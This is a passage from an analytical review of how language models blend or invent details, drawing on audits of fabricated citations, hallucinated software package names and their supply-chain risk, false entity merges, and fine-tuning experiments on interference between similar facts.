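One false merge involved two women named Eleonora Gonzaga. GPT-5.1 had listed an Eleonora Gonzaga as an influence on Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino whose mother had that name. The system attached this fact to a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor in 1622. The empress's entry therefore blended the two women and listed her as an influence on a duke from the previous century.

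The 2 percent rate probably understates the difficulty of ambiguous names. Only about 8 percent of the entries share their name with another, so many of the merges in the sample were presumably easy. Still, a database that used names alone, without descriptions, would have conflated 131,990 entities. In a smaller trial without the second comparison, the system wrongly merged 5 of 100 items that should have had new entries.

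These errors do not show that GPT-5.1 confuses namesakes. In the Gonzaga case, its original statement fitted the duke's mother, and GPT-5-mini made the mistake when it linked the name to an entry. The researchers included each entity's description when they asked for facts about it, which helped GPT-5.1 answer about the right one. In a hand check of 200 facts, 94.5 percent were true and 2 percent false, but the published results do not show whether any of the false ones were true of a namesake.

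Database builders generally treat false merges as the worse error. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) explains that false splits leave duplicate and incomplete records, whereas false merges add incorrect links that spread to later searches and to models trained on the data. *AutoOntic* (2026), another system for building databases from text, instructs the language model to prefer a missed merge to a wrong one, because a missed merge leaves both records intact. In its first comparison, GPT-5-mini could similarly answer "unsure" and leave the name without a link.

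## Audits of generated citations

A citation has only a few parts, and public indexes show which combinations are real, so a checker can often trace a false citation to its sources. Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, traced one from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Niimi asked the model for recent papers on RFM analysis, which marketers use to rank customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, and it cited a 2010 article that does not exist.

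| Part of the reference | Real source |
|---|---|
| Authors Chitturi and Raghunathan | Co-authors of a 2007 paper on what consumers want from a product's design |
| Authors Sciandra and Sikora | None identified |
| Title opening, "RFM and CLV:" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee |
| Rest of the title | None; Niimi considers it fictitious |
| *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
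| Volume and page numbers | None; Niimi considers them fictitious |

The first two surnames are good evidence of borrowing because they appear together on a real marketing paper, although the model got both initials wrong. The journal is weaker evidence, since anyone inventing an article on this topic might choose it. The reference is therefore partly blended from real sources and partly invented.

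### Famous papers come out better

Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computing topics and looked up all 100 citations in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi matched papers mainly by title, so a citation with a real title but the wrong authors would be counted among the 68.

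Niimi used citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in training text. For each answer that matched a real paper, Niimi used a small language model to turn the generated reference and the correct one into lists of numbers, then calculated their cosine similarity. The similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75), by about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in citations. A reference with serious errors can still score fairly high; one with the wrong co-authors, journal, volume and pages scored 0.80.

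To look for a turning point, Niimi rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and fitted an S-shaped curve. If *c* is the number of citations, the curve is

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.360 - 0.523 \ln c}}$$

The fitted curve reaches one half at about 90 citations, where Niimi thinks the model begins to shift from making up details to recalling them. Niimi also places near-verbatim recall at 1,248 citations, the lowest count in a cluster of almost perfect references. Neither number marks a sharp change. The curve is only at about 0.8 at 1,248 citations, and Niimi's examples of errors include papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

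### Which details the model learns first

Among the 68 partly wrong references, the accuracy of titles and first authors began to rise at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a paper's title and first author in online discussions, but rarely give the other details outside reference lists. A model may therefore have learned the title well but the co-authors hardly at all. It then has to omit their names, invent them or take them from another paper.

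Years did not follow this pattern. The model was no more likely to give the right year for famous papers than for obscure ones (r = 0.04). Niimi concludes that the model seldom recalls a paper's year and instead estimates it from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four references in Niimi's table of representative errors are dated 2023, although the real papers are from 2020 to 2022. Under either explanation, the model guessed the year rather than borrowing it from a similar paper.

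The model probably remembers years better than the missing correlation suggests. Niimi excluded the 15 fully correct references from this analysis, so a famous paper whose other details were all correct was included only if its year, volume or pages were wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that newer models with web search gave the correct year in 98.7 percent of references to highly cited papers and 88.3 percent of references overall.

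### A blend of famous papers

The error with 19,612 citations is the clearest blend in Niimi's study. GPT-4.1 generated a false reference to a 2023 article called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Communications of the ACM*. Goodfellow's team wrote two papers on this technique, which trains two neural networks against each other. They presented "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and published "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. The false reference combines the first paper's title with the second paper's journal.

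Niimi notes that the subtitle belongs to neither paper and resembles the wording of surveys in the field. It also exactly matches the subtitle of "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", a well-known 2013 survey whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote both of Goodfellow's papers. The model seems to have fitted the volume number to the year it had already chosen, rather than copying it or guessing at random. It gave volume 66, which is correct for 2023, since the 2020 article is in volume 63.

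Lack of training text is a poor explanation for an error about papers this famous. Niimi suggests that the records interfered with each other because their titles and authors are so similar, and compares the result to the "spurious attractors" of older memory networks, a theory discussed later. This comparison is only an analogy, and the model might instead have recalled one paper correctly, then added a subtitle to make it look like the recent work the prompt asked for.

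### Whether models leave details out

GPT-4.1 could have left the volume and pages of that reference blank, because Niimi's prompt told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure. The paper nevertheless describes the output format as "effectively disabling IDK responses", meaning "I don't know". This is partly right, since the model had to return five papers and could not add any explanation, but it could still omit a journal or a page number. One of the invented papers, on tabular data, appears without a volume or page numbers, which the model seems to have left out while making up the title. Niimi does not report how often the model left fields blank.

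Rao and Callison-Burch counted omissions in references generated by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which could search the web. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 papers (both authors if a paper had only two) and asked for a full reference to each. Of the 2,793 references, 50.9 percent were entirely correct. They also classified each field, such as the year or the journal.

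| Result | Share of fields |
|---|---|
| Correct | 83.6% |
| Missing | 10.1% |
| Partly correct | 3.5% |
| Invented | 1.8% |
| From another real paper, or the wrong version of this one | 1.0% |

These models omitted a detail about ten times as often as they visibly borrowed one. Some omissions are not evidence of caution, since people often leave out issue numbers too, and the count includes 23 replies with no usable reference. When the author or year was wrong, the journal and the paper's digital identifier were usually wrong as well. This suggests that the model had often found the wrong paper and copied its details, which is closer to swapping whole items than to blending them.

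Models are much less restrained when they have no web search and must supply a fixed number of references. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models 144 research questions and requested five or eight references per answer, depending on the prompt. When they changed the basic five-reference prompt to require recent work, the share of GPT-4o's references that they could confirm as real fell from 23.5 to 1.9 percent, but the model still supplied five per answer. Giving fewer would have broken the instructions, so the experiment does not show whether it would have given fewer if allowed.

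In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser gave ten models identical prompts and let the number of references vary. Naser could not confirm 11.4 percent of GPT-5-mini's 3,555 references or 23.3 percent of GPT-5-nano's 3,293. The other eight models each gave between 6,802 and 8,952 references, and the share that Naser could not confirm ranged from 28.9 to 56.8 percent. The GPT-5 models may have left out more doubtful references, but they may also recall the literature more accurately. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 replies included any.

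### Recombined and chimeric references

Zhao, Tang and Qian read through the references they could not confirm and describe several recurring types. In "author bricolage", the model combines surnames that sound right for the field into a team that never wrote a paper together. "Title drift" is a near-paraphrase of a real title, and "venue laundering" attributes a title to a real journal or conference that never published it. The researchers do not say how common each type was. They also did not trace the surnames to particular papers, so such an author list could combine names from two real papers or reflect which names are common in the field.

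İlter found nine "chimeric" references in survey papers on language models. One attributes REPE, a real language-processing method, to Zhang, Chen and Zhao, though its authors are Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou. Another gives the correct identifier for the paper Self-Refine but lists the wrong authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A third keeps the lead author of a study of moral bias but changes Cigdem Turan to "Ceyda Turan" and Nico Andersen to "Nora Andersen", and names the wrong journal.

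All three references are based mainly on one real paper each. İlter describes the new authors as invented and does not name a second paper as their source. The moral bias reference looks more like a distorted memory of one paper than a mixture of two. These references are at most partial blends, although İlter calls the process "recombination". İlter's caution about human authors and reference managers also applies to them.

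The best evidence that a model combined specific papers comes from a case where researchers had supplied those papers in the prompt. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the share of false references ranged from 14.2 to 94.9 percent across models. In artificial intelligence, every reference from xAI's Grok 4 was false. The researchers checked these by hand and found that the model had made most of them by combining parts of the example papers in the prompt. Because they knew the likely sources in advance, a chance match is implausible. These blends drew on the prompt, so they are weak evidence of how models mix stored facts.

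### False references in published papers

False references are far less common in published papers than in model output, because authors can catch a model's errors before publication. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints. The researchers counted references whose titles matched nothing in several indexes. Some real references always go unmatched because of bad formatting or gaps in the indexes, so they subtracted the rate from before ChatGPT's release. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in the medical archive PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 false references in 2025. In a set of bioRxiv preprints,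 85.3 percent of the unmatched references were still in the versions published after peer review.

Other teams report how many papers contain at least one false reference. For a letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team's detection system had a precision of 91 percent, according to an extract from the letter in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated was not. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed.

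Two smaller audits relied more on checking by hand. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared papers from four supercomputing conferences in 2021 with those from 2025. It found 38 cited titles that were untraceable or substantially reworded in the 2025 papers and none in the 2021 papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) studied computing education research and found that references with provably false details at the field's main conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

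| Audit | Papers | Share with a false reference | Does a real title with the wrong authors count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDRAP, on the *Lancet* letter | Biomedical, early 2026 | 0.36% | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.61% | No |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% | Yes |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four supercomputing conferences, 2025 | 3.7% | In a separate count |
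| İlter | 50 surveys on language models, 2025–26 | 8% (4 papers) | Usually not |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the teams studied different fields and used different definitions. İlter's figure is also based on only 13 fabricated references, which are 0.14 percent of the 9,012 that İlter could check, and 11 of the 13 are in two papers.

### False alarms and ordinary mistakes

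İlter's first version of the audit, from January 2026, reported that 17 percent of references led nowhere. İlter withdrew that result in November after finding that the software had caused it. When the software read references from PDF files, it often lost the space after a paper's identifier and ran the identifier into the next words, so the lookup failed. It also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. Once İlter used the authors' source files, 652 of the 939 references in the original count led to the correct work. None of the 939 turned out to be fabricated, and the software had missed all 13 real fabrications.

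Denny and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the paper. Of these, 229 were correct in the published PDF but wrong in the publisher's database, and another 188 were acceptable variations. An automatic joint check of title and authors would have reported many of these 417 references as blends.

Some references are wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with a language model. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, in 16 conference papers. They traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Authors may have copied the title from there or from each other. Repetition across papers is not good evidence that a model made the error, because one bad record can spread in the same way.

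### How many are blends

None of these audits gives the share of false references that are blends, and most could not have measured it. The audits by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, by Topaz's team and by Xu and colleagues looked only for titles that do not exist, so a real title with another paper's authors would have passed. İlter compared authors, but only for references whose titles did not match a real record closely enough to pass the first check. The number of blends could therefore rise while the number of fabricated references fell, and the headline rates would not show the rise.

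Denny and colleagues looked for real titles with the wrong authors. One generated reference has the title of a 2023 paper on using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to solve beginners' programming problems, but lists three other people as authors. The researchers found no record of these three publishing together, and one name looks like a misspelling of a well-known scholar's. The reference could be a blend, but the researchers did not identify another paper as the source of the names.

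*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* comes closest to breaking down false citations by type. In it, Samar Ansari sorted 100 false citations that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Ansari judged that 66 were completely fabricated and 27 mixed real and false parts. One of the 27 has the real title of a paper on testing models' reasoning, but leaves out two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it and names the wrong conference. Another lists the researchers who wrote a real 2020 paper on power systems, but gives a title they did not use.

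The 27 percent figure is not the share of false citations that are blends, because the category also includes real authors with an invented title and real titles with invented authors, neither of which has a second source. Some of the 66 "complete fabrications" could also contain borrowed parts that nobody looked for. Ansari did all the classification alone, and the sample contains only errors that GPTZero's tool could detect. Ansari also lists four citations whose identifier belongs to a different real paper. These identifiers may not have been borrowed, since arXiv numbers its papers in sequence and a made-up number will often match a real paper.

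Real author names don't prove blending either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that when the authors on false references matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8 percent more publications than the authors on comparable real references. A model could produce this pattern by taking authors from a particular famous paper or by filling in prominent names from the field. An auditor could distinguish the two by checking how often two or more of the listed authors have written a paper together, compared with random groups of equally prominent researchers. No published audit seems to have done this.

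## Audits of generated code

A software package is ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs. Python programmers get most packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. No two packages in a registry have the same name, so an auditor can look up any name a model gives and see whether the package exists. Showing where an invented name came from is harder, because package names are short and reuse the same common words.

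The best-traced blend is `react-codeshift`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, reports finding the name in 237 public code repositories, in instruction files for AI coding agents. No package had that name, but two real packages for rewriting code had similar ones. `jscodeshift` rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and `react-codemod` is a set of rewriting rules for React, a popular tool for building web pages. "React" appears in so many package names that it would be weak evidence of a blend on its own, but "codeshift" is distinctive.

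A model could produce such a name because it writes one token at a time. After "react-code", both "mod" and "shift" are plausible continuations, since programmers use the two tools together, and the model doesn't check the finished name against a registry. If invented names came mainly from unlucky choices between continuations, a model that always took the most likely token would rarely produce one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that this setting lowered the share of invented Python packages only from 24.7 to 19.3 percent.

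Eriksen traced all 237 repositories to one set of changes from October 2025, and nearly all are direct copies of the repository containing those changes. They are therefore evidence of a single error that people copied, not 237 separate model errors. The wrong AugMix title in conference papers spread the same way.

### The first large audit

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. The study, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is a baseline for later audits. They tested 16 models in Python and 14 of those in JavaScript, with 19,200 prompts per language. Half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

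The researchers collected package names by searching each answer for install commands, asking the same model which packages its code needed, and asking it which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's January 2024 list. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7 percent were invented, covering 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2 percent for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the open ones.

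This design gave the models little chance to leave a name out, because when the researchers asked which packages some code needed, they told the model to begin its answer with the name of one. Install commands that a model wrote without being asked are a fairer test. In Python, 14 of the 16 models had a lower error rate in those commands than overall. CodeLlama-7B's rate was 16.2 percent in the commands and 26.1 percent overall, while GPT-4's was about 4 percent in both. Requiring a name may therefore have added errors in some of the weaker models, but the rates may also differ because models write install commands mainly for packages they have learned well.

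Some models could have omitted many of the false names. The researchers showed four models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75 percent of the time, even about names they had invented. The fourth, CodeLlama, accepted most names as valid.

Many of the errors also recurred. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented name, ten times each. In 43 percent of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39 percent it never did. A name that returns every time is unlikely to be a random slip, but a model could repeat a blend just as reliably as a name it had made up from scratch.

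### How close the invented names are to real ones

Spracklen and colleagues measured the Levenshtein distance from each of 76,489 invented Python package names to the nearest real one. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one name into another.

The results changed as other writers repeated them. Gooding's *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (2025) summarised them for the security firm Socket and described the most distant names as "fully fabricated". BleepingComputer's *AI-hallucinated code dependencies become new supply chain risk* (2025) presented the distances as three origins for the names. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, written for Aikido, then credited researchers at USENIX with finding that 38 percent of the names were "conflations like express-mongoose".

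| Edits to the nearest real name | Share in the study | Gooding | BleepingComputer | Durnas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.4% | 13%, simple typos | 13%, typos | 13%, typo variants |
| 3–5 | 37.9% | 38%, moderately similar | 38%, inspired by real packages | 38%, conflations |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | Nearly half, fully fabricated | 51%, completely fabricated | 51%, pure fabrications |

Spracklen and colleagues measured only string distance. They did not test for conflation, which would have meant looking for a second package that could have supplied the rest of a name. The later figures add up to 102 percent, possibly because they treat 51 percent as the share of names more than five edits from a real one, when it is the share within five edits.

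String distance is a poor substitute for tracing a name's sources. Durnas reports that models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, a shortened form of the real install name `huggingface_hub[cli]`. The false name is only four edits from `huggingface_hub`, which would put it among the "conflations" even though it has a single source. `express-mongoose` does combine the names of two JavaScript packages, Express and Mongoose, but it is eight edits from `mongoose` and nine from `express`, so it would count as a pure fabrication if those were its nearest neighbours.

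A more basic problem with the example is that `express-mongoose` exists. npm's *express-mongoose* page shows a working package with a 2011 copyright notice, and Socket's *mongoose-express* page shows that the reversed name is real too. A model that blends two names can therefore produce the name of an existing package by accident, and a registry check would not count the error. The example also cannot have come from the distance analysis, which covered only Python names.

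In the study's one measurement of borrowed names, 8.7 percent of the invented Python package names were the names of real JavaScript packages on npm. Recommending one of these for Python is closer to swapping a whole item than to blending two. But npm listed 5.1 million packages at the time, so a plausible made-up name would sometimes match one by chance. The study does not estimate how often this happened.

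### Five models from 2026

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The paper's first version, from May, reported that 4.6 to 6.1 percent of package mentions were invented. In November, Churilov rechecked the names against the live registries and lowered the range to 3.6–5.0 percent.

The largest correction concerned Python packages, which a programmer installs under one name but may load under another. For example, a program that uses `opencv-python` contains the line `import cv2`. The May version had counted many correct loading names as invented packages.

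| Model | Study | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Spracklen and colleagues | 26.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Churilov | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 5.6% | 2.7% |
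| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 6.0% | 2.7% |

The newer models all have a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo in JavaScript and a higher one in Python. Small differences between the studies mean little because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas most of the names in the earlier study came from follow-up questions.

All five newer models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the average in the earlier study. Churilov suggests that the cause is Python's more varied naming. A Python package name may be a single word or several parts joined by hyphens, underscores or dots, and the name used to load the package may be different. This gives a model more ways to combine familiar parts into a wrong name. The explanation fits blending, but Churilov did not test it or trace the parts to particular packages. Some of the gap may also come from miscounting. The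 correction for loading names used a list of about 1,157 common ones, so rarer valid names are still counted as invented, which inflates the error count only for Python.

An invented package name can be hard to trace to its sources. In one of the few examples that Churilov prints, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to load `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which would belong to a family of packages for monitoring software. That family includes `exporter-jaeger` and `exporter-trace-otlp-http`, so the invented name could be a blend of the two. But it also follows the family's naming pattern so closely that a model could have built it from the pattern alone.

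All five models had 104 invented package names in common. Of these, 54 are a single edit from the name of a real package, which looks more like a slip in one name than a mixture of two. But near matches are easy to find by chance, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Churilov dropped a limit of two edits because 81 of the 104 names met it. Shared errors could come from web pages that call a package by an informal name, or from naming patterns that every model has learned. Different models could also confuse the same two packages, but their agreement does not show that they did.

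GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, but the lowest share of answers containing one, at 2.2 percent. It returned no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts, far more than any other model. The missing answers prevented some errors, but Churilov ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting, and the count does not show how many of them reflect doubt about a package.

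Invented package names are a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under one, and people or AI agents who follow a model's advice may install it. Churilov found that about 1 percent of the invented names had become registered packages within roughly six months, and at least one of these contained malware.

### Flagged names that exist

A package name can be wrong for the task and still be in the registry. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, looked for such names in code generated by two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their system first checked whether each name was on PyPI. If it was, a classifier judged whether the package looked suspicious, mainly from how many maintainers it had and whether it linked to a public code page.

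The system flagged 179 of 823 names. Of the flagged names, 89 were not on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe the other 90, which were on PyPI, as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes of well-known packages, and conclude that a registry check alone would have missed half of the flagged names.

Many of the flags may not point to errors, because 54 of the 90 are for names that programmers use to load a real package, which can differ from the name they use to install it. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but load it as `PIL`, and they install the search library `faiss-cpu` but load it as `faiss`. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 54 flags and `faiss` for 10, and the rest are for `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. Where the model wrote these names in import statements, the code was probably correct. It would be wrong only if the model had told the user to install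 a package by the loading name. Raj and Sahu corrected for loading names, but only when PyPI had no package with the same name.

The result is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because Raj and Sahu designed 105 of the 300 prompts to provoke invented names. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, tested six models on realistic programming tasks. The rate of invented packages was close to zero once they matched the names used to load packages to the packages' own names. On a separate set of prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, their check for suspicious packages raised ten flags, all on two real packages. They do not claim that either package is harmful.

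A model may also have invented a package name before anyone registered it. Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` in January 2026 as a harmless placeholder, so the name would now pass a simple registry check. To avoid this problem, Churilov compared the date of each package with the date of the model's answer.

### Commands, functions and arguments

Blending can also affect the code that uses a package. The instruction files Eriksen found contained a full command that included `react-codeshift`. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), a security audit of an instruction file, contains a working version of the command. The audited file has the same title as one of the files in which Eriksen found the error.

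| Part of the command | False version | Working version |
|---|---|---|
| Program to run | `react-codeshift` | `jscodeshift` |
| Option that selects the rewriting rule | `--transform` | `-t`, the short form of `--transform` |
| Collection that holds the rule | `react-codeshift` | `react-codemod` |
| File with the rule | `rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js` | `rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js` |

The false name appears in both places where the working command has a real one. The option belongs to `jscodeshift` and the file to `react-codemod`, so the command combines details of both tools. This combination is much stronger evidence of mixing than the false name alone, which a model could have built from common words. It is still one case, and nobody has published the model's original prompt, which might have included text about either tool.

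Functions and their arguments raise a further difficulty, because libraries change between versions. Suppose a model is writing Python code for Polars, a library for handling tables, and produces this line to put the highest prices first:

`df.sort("price", ascending=False)`

The line fails because the `sort` function in Polars takes the argument `descending`, not `ascending`. The rival library pandas has a `sort_values` function that accepts `ascending`, so the line looks like a blend of a Polars function and a pandas argument. However, old versions of pandas also had a `sort` function that accepted `ascending`. The model may have reproduced a complete line of old pandas code in the wrong library, which would be a whole-item swap. An auditor who checked only the current versions of both libraries would classify the error as a blend.

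## Training experiments on facts that resemble one another

An audit starts from a wrong answer and looks for its sources, usually without access to what the model learned. An experimenter can instead teach a model facts that resemble its existing ones to a known degree, and then check which of its answers change. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* using fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

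The researchers first reproduced a known side effect of fine-tuning, in which learning new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. They sorted questions, such as which country a place is in, by whether the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B already knew the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on other known facts left out of training. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93 percent while the model was adjusting to the question format, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96 percent, so very little of the loss came from fine-tuning itself. Two larger models lost 11 to 12 points by the same comparison.

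### Invented places with familiar names

To find out why new facts damage old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. They named some by recombining tokens from real place names, so that "Bergadena" joins the start of Bergamo to the end of Pasadena. They gave others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". For both kinds, the question was which country the place is in. After fine-tuning, they asked the model about real cities whose countries it had known before.

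The model learned all the new facts, whether they used city-like names or identifiers. Its accuracy on real cities fell 39 points from its peak with a million city-like names, but 0 to 4 points with identifiers, whether there were a thousand of them or a million.

A second experiment varied the resemblance in steps. The researchers made some of the city-like names less familiar by replacing one or two of their tokens with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average key overlap, or cosine similarity, between each kind of name and real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 names of each kind.

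| New names | Key overlap with real cities | Accuracy lost on real cities |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses follow the overlap exactly, and fine-tuning cannot have created the overlap, because the researchers measured it before fine-tuning. But these figures are averages over four kinds of name. A stronger test would compare individual cities to see whether those most similar to the new names had the largest losses.

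Kaplan and colleagues also measured how much training changed the hidden state for each real city at a middle layer. They defined drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the states before and after training. Drift reached about 0.05 early in training with both kinds of name, as the model learned the question format. It stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 0.11 with city-like names.

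These results count against two other explanations. One is that the model runs out of room, so new facts push out old ones. In that case, a million facts about identifiers should have pushed out many old facts too. The other is that the model may learn to guess during fine-tuning, because every training example rewards an answer, even when the place is new to the model. But the model got the same practice at answering with both kinds of name. Either explanation could account for the few points lost with identifiers, but not for the gap between 39 points and 4. All the identifiers begin with "Loc_", which weakens the comparison because it may make them unusually easy to distinguish from city names.

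### Protecting old facts with self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of the loss. They trained the model briefly on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then continued training on known and new facts together, but penalised the model whenever its probabilities for the next token moved away from those of the copy. This method is self-distillation, and it minimises

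$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

where the first term measures errors on the training examples, the second measures the distance from the frozen copy, and λ sets the balance between them.

In the first experiment, self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that limit how much the weights change worked much less well. The best of them left accuracy on old facts at 83 percent, compared with 91 percent for self-distillation. With a standard set of 15,000 instructions and responses, self-distillation also reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7, although this was measured on only 229 questions.

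The penalty worked even when it covered only a small part of the vocabulary. With 10,000 city-like names, applying it only to the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position held the loss to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, the same as with no penalty. The most likely tokens presumably include the names of plausible countries, so this suggests that other likely answers were displacing the old ones.

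### Where the wrong answers came from

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate their finding with a model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece and then also places Milan there. This kind of borrowing could produce a blend, but they mainly measure lost accuracy and do not report how often a wrong answer was the country of a similar new name. Even a match would prove little, because a million names spread evenly over the world's countries would put thousands in each, so the match could be a coincidence.

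The measurements in their appendices are mixed. After training, the average cosine similarity between hidden states for real cities and those for the new names fell by about 0.09. The overlap between the model's leading candidate answers for a new name and for a real city in the same country also fell, from about 45 to 17 percent. Neither change is what one would expect if real cities were simply merging with the new ones. But these are averages over many pairs, so a city could still pick up the country of one particular neighbour.

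In some runs of another appendix experiment, the researchers paired the city-like names with invented countries or random labels instead of real countries, and the loss was still 38 to 41 points. If the model then placed Milan in a country that existed only in the fine-tuning data, it must have taken the answer from that data. Counting such answers would show how much of the damage comes from borrowing, but the paper gives only the total loss.

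A model can lose access to an old fact without mixing in details from a similar one. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two groups of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with the second group's. Recall of the first group collapsed but later partly recovered, although the model never saw those biographies again, so many of the facts must have survived. In a simplified network that behaved the same way, the collapse came from a shift that affected all the old facts together and favoured the new answers in general. A slower drift pulled each old fact towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. Only the slower drift resembles mixing in details from a similar fact, and researchers cannot distinguish the two effects from an accuracy score alone.

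If fine-tuning does replace one detail with a neighbour's, the result can be a blend even though the model's other knowledge is intact. Suppose a model knows that Milan is in Italy, is the capital of Lombardy and has an opera house named La Scala. Fine-tuning on Bergadena, a city in Greece, changes only the country the model associates with Milan. Asked to describe Milan, the model now writes that it is the capital of Lombardy, lies in Greece and is home to La Scala. If fine-tuning had changed every detail to Bergadena's, the description would be a whole-item swap. Kaplan and colleagues asked for a single fact about each city, so their results cannot show whether blends or whole-item swaps are more common. They also trained the model to answer every question, so it had no practice at leaving out a country it was no longer sure of.

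### Knowledge overshadowing

Facts can also interfere when a model learns them at the same time. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a common condition in a question suppresses a rarer one. They asked OLMo, an open model with public training data, to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included Fei-Fei Li, but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones.

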